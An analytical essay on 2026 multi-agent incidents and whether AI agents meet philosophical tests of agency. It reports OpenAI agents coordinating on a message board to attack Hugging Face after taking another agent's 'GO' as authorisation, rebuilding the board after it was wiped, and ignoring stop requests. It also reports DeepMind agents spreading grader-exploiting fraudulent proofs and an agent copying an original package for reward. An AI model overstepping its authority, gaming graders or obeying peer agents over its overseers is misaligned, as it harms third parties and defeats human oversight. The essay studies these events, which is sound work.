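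A third reading, between the other two, is that the agents obeyed instructions but took them from the wrong source. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents on some tasks, and they may have treated messages on the board as orders. In one exchange that OpenAI describes, an agent wanted to run code on Hugging Face's system but noted that nobody had authorised it to attack a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation and continued, whereas an agent with a firm aim of its own wouldn't have needed permission.

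Over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing joined it. Some agents read the board, called the attack unethical and declined to take part, and OpenAI says a few took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data.

Two changes to the test would help separate the readings. OpenAI could accept "this task is impossible" as a correct answer. If the agents then stopped looking for ways to cheat, they had been trying too hard to complete an assignment. OpenAI could also tell agents mid-run that they had already passed. An agent that kept working for the group would have an aim beyond its own task, whether it got that aim from training or from its peers. Wijk and colleagues had no access to the internal model, so they couldn't make either change.

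In a related OpenAI test, models attacked the surrounding infrastructure less than a hundredth as often when they had ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. This suggests that the agents' aim depended heavily on the circumstances and wasn't a fixed purpose they would pursue anywhere.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

The high rate of joining may overstate how much the agents influenced one another. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The agents that joined the attack may already have been inclined to do so, rather than persuaded by other agents.

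An experiment could separate these explanations by taking agents that rarely cheat when they work alone and showing a random half of them a teammate's cheat that the grader accepted. If that half then cheated much more often than the rest, the example would be the cause, because the groups would otherwise be alike.

That result would still fit both the tool reading and the agent reading. An agent might copy a teammate's cheat because it takes the cheat's acceptance as a sign that the task allows it, or because it is aiming at the score. Explicitly forbidding the cheat should stop the first kind of copying but not the second.

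The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes how cheating spread among Google DeepMind agents that were writing mathematical proofs in Lean. One agent discovered a flaw in the grader. The platform automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library, where other agents, apparently looking only for good techniques, found the fraudulent proofs. The group had soon "solved" all 34 remaining problems. The agents had been told not to cheat, which counts against the idea that they were only following instructions, although some may have copied the proofs without realising that they were fraudulent. The Fermat agents did the same kind of work, but Anthropic independently rechecked the whole proof, and another program confirmed that the final statement was Fermat's. The difference in honesty between the two groups may therefore be due as much to the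 checking as to the agents.

### Other incidents

While investigating the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI found that its agents had also overstepped in training. One agent, whose task was to recreate a software package, got hold of the original and copied it into its answer, which earned a high reward. It had first considered whether this was allowed and concluded that it only needed to solve the task. In a British government test that began in July, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope they had been given. OpenAI says two of these involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another laboratory's models.

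Either reading could explain why the agent copied the software package. It may have pursued the instruction to produce a working package too persistently, or it may have been seeking the reward. OpenAI could test this by setting the same task again and stating that a copy doesn't count. An agent that had only misjudged what the task allowed should then write its own version, while one that was seeking the reward would probably look for another shortcut.

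### Whether the agents meet the usual tests of agency

Margaryan (2025) argues in *AI is not an agent*, an essay for the Oxford Internet Institute, that AI is a tool and should stay under human control. On this view, an agent acts with forethought, intentionality, "self-reactiveness" and "self-reflexivity", which machines currently can't do. The psychologist Albert Bandura described human agency in almost the same terms. In his account, people anticipate outcomes, form intentions and plans, regulate their own conduct and examine their own thinking.

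The agents of 2026 do well on the first two. One agent on the ExploitGym message board divided the work among hundreds of others and warned against duplicating it. The Fermat agents kept to a plan for 11 days while revising it.

There is also some evidence of self-regulation. On the last day of the Fermat run, an agent learned that another agent had objected to a lemma it had approved. It rechecked its argument, found a mistake and decided to post a correction promptly.

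Self-reflection is the most doubtful of the four. Some agents wrote that the attack on Hugging Face was wrong and stayed out of it, but others wrote much the same and carried on. As the role-play view would lead us to expect, a model can write that something is wrong because a thoughtful character would object at that point. In these transcripts, the written reflection sometimes changed what the agent did next, which is the useful thing to check.

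Margaryan's essay appeared a year before these events, and its description of what machines can do is now out of date. If the four features have to involve conscious experience, transcripts can't show whether an agent has them. The advice to keep people in charge doesn't depend on whether agents have these features, and the Hugging Face incident is a good reason to follow it.

*AI Wellbeing*, by Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, goes furthest in the other direction, counting the sentences that language agents store and act on as beliefs and desires. Its examples include the characters in Smallville, a simulated town where each agent starts with a written backstory that includes its goals. The ExploitGym agents also had goals written in files. The agent that founded the message board had less budget left than a newcomer with the same task, so it sent the newcomer a text file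 of findings and unfinished projects, and the newcomer took over the work.

But a file doesn't determine which of its sentences an agent will act on. Every ExploitGym agent had instructions in its record to use only the specified weakness, yet hundreds acted on something else. The model's weights matter at least as much as the file, because they determine how the model responds to what it reads. Before calling a stored goal a desire, we would need to edit it and see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match. Even then, it might be a desire only in the sense that a car's navigation system has one.

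In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook rates AI systems on eight dimensions: autonomy, goal-directedness, reflexivity, structural coherence, embodiment, flexibility, learning and temporal coherence (whether earlier and later actions fit together). Crook concludes that modern systems are neither traditional tools nor full agents. The paper's main example, a video recommendation system, scores high on goal-directedness. It scores low to moderate on autonomy because it acts only when a user prompts it, and it has no long-term memory.

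Someone still has to start a software agent, but it can then work for days without further prompting, using its notes to connect one day's work with another's. It is also slightly more reflexive than the recommender, though it too has no body.

Crook's argument about danger applies well to software agents. People recognise agents by superficial signs such as a body or self-propelled movement, so they may not notice when a system without these signs is working against them. Something like this happened at OpenAI. On 4 July, before the Hugging Face attack, heavy activity by agents caused an internal service to fail. The security team repaired it and unknowingly wiped the agents' earlier message board. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages in late May, but the people who handled the failure saw only a server fault. The agents rebuilt their board within days.

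Chai and Railton, who also treat agency as a matter of degree, point out that an agent's end goals need not be set by someone else, since animals and people revise their own. They add in a footnote that an organised group of agents can itself be an agent. The ExploitGym message board comes close to this. Its projects survived when the founder handed over its work, and agents assigned tasks, shared results and vetoed one another's proposals. But they got in each other's way and ignored requests to stop, and the attack faded when its main coordinators all stopped running on 12 July. If the group had a goal of its own, it held that goal only weakly and for about four days.
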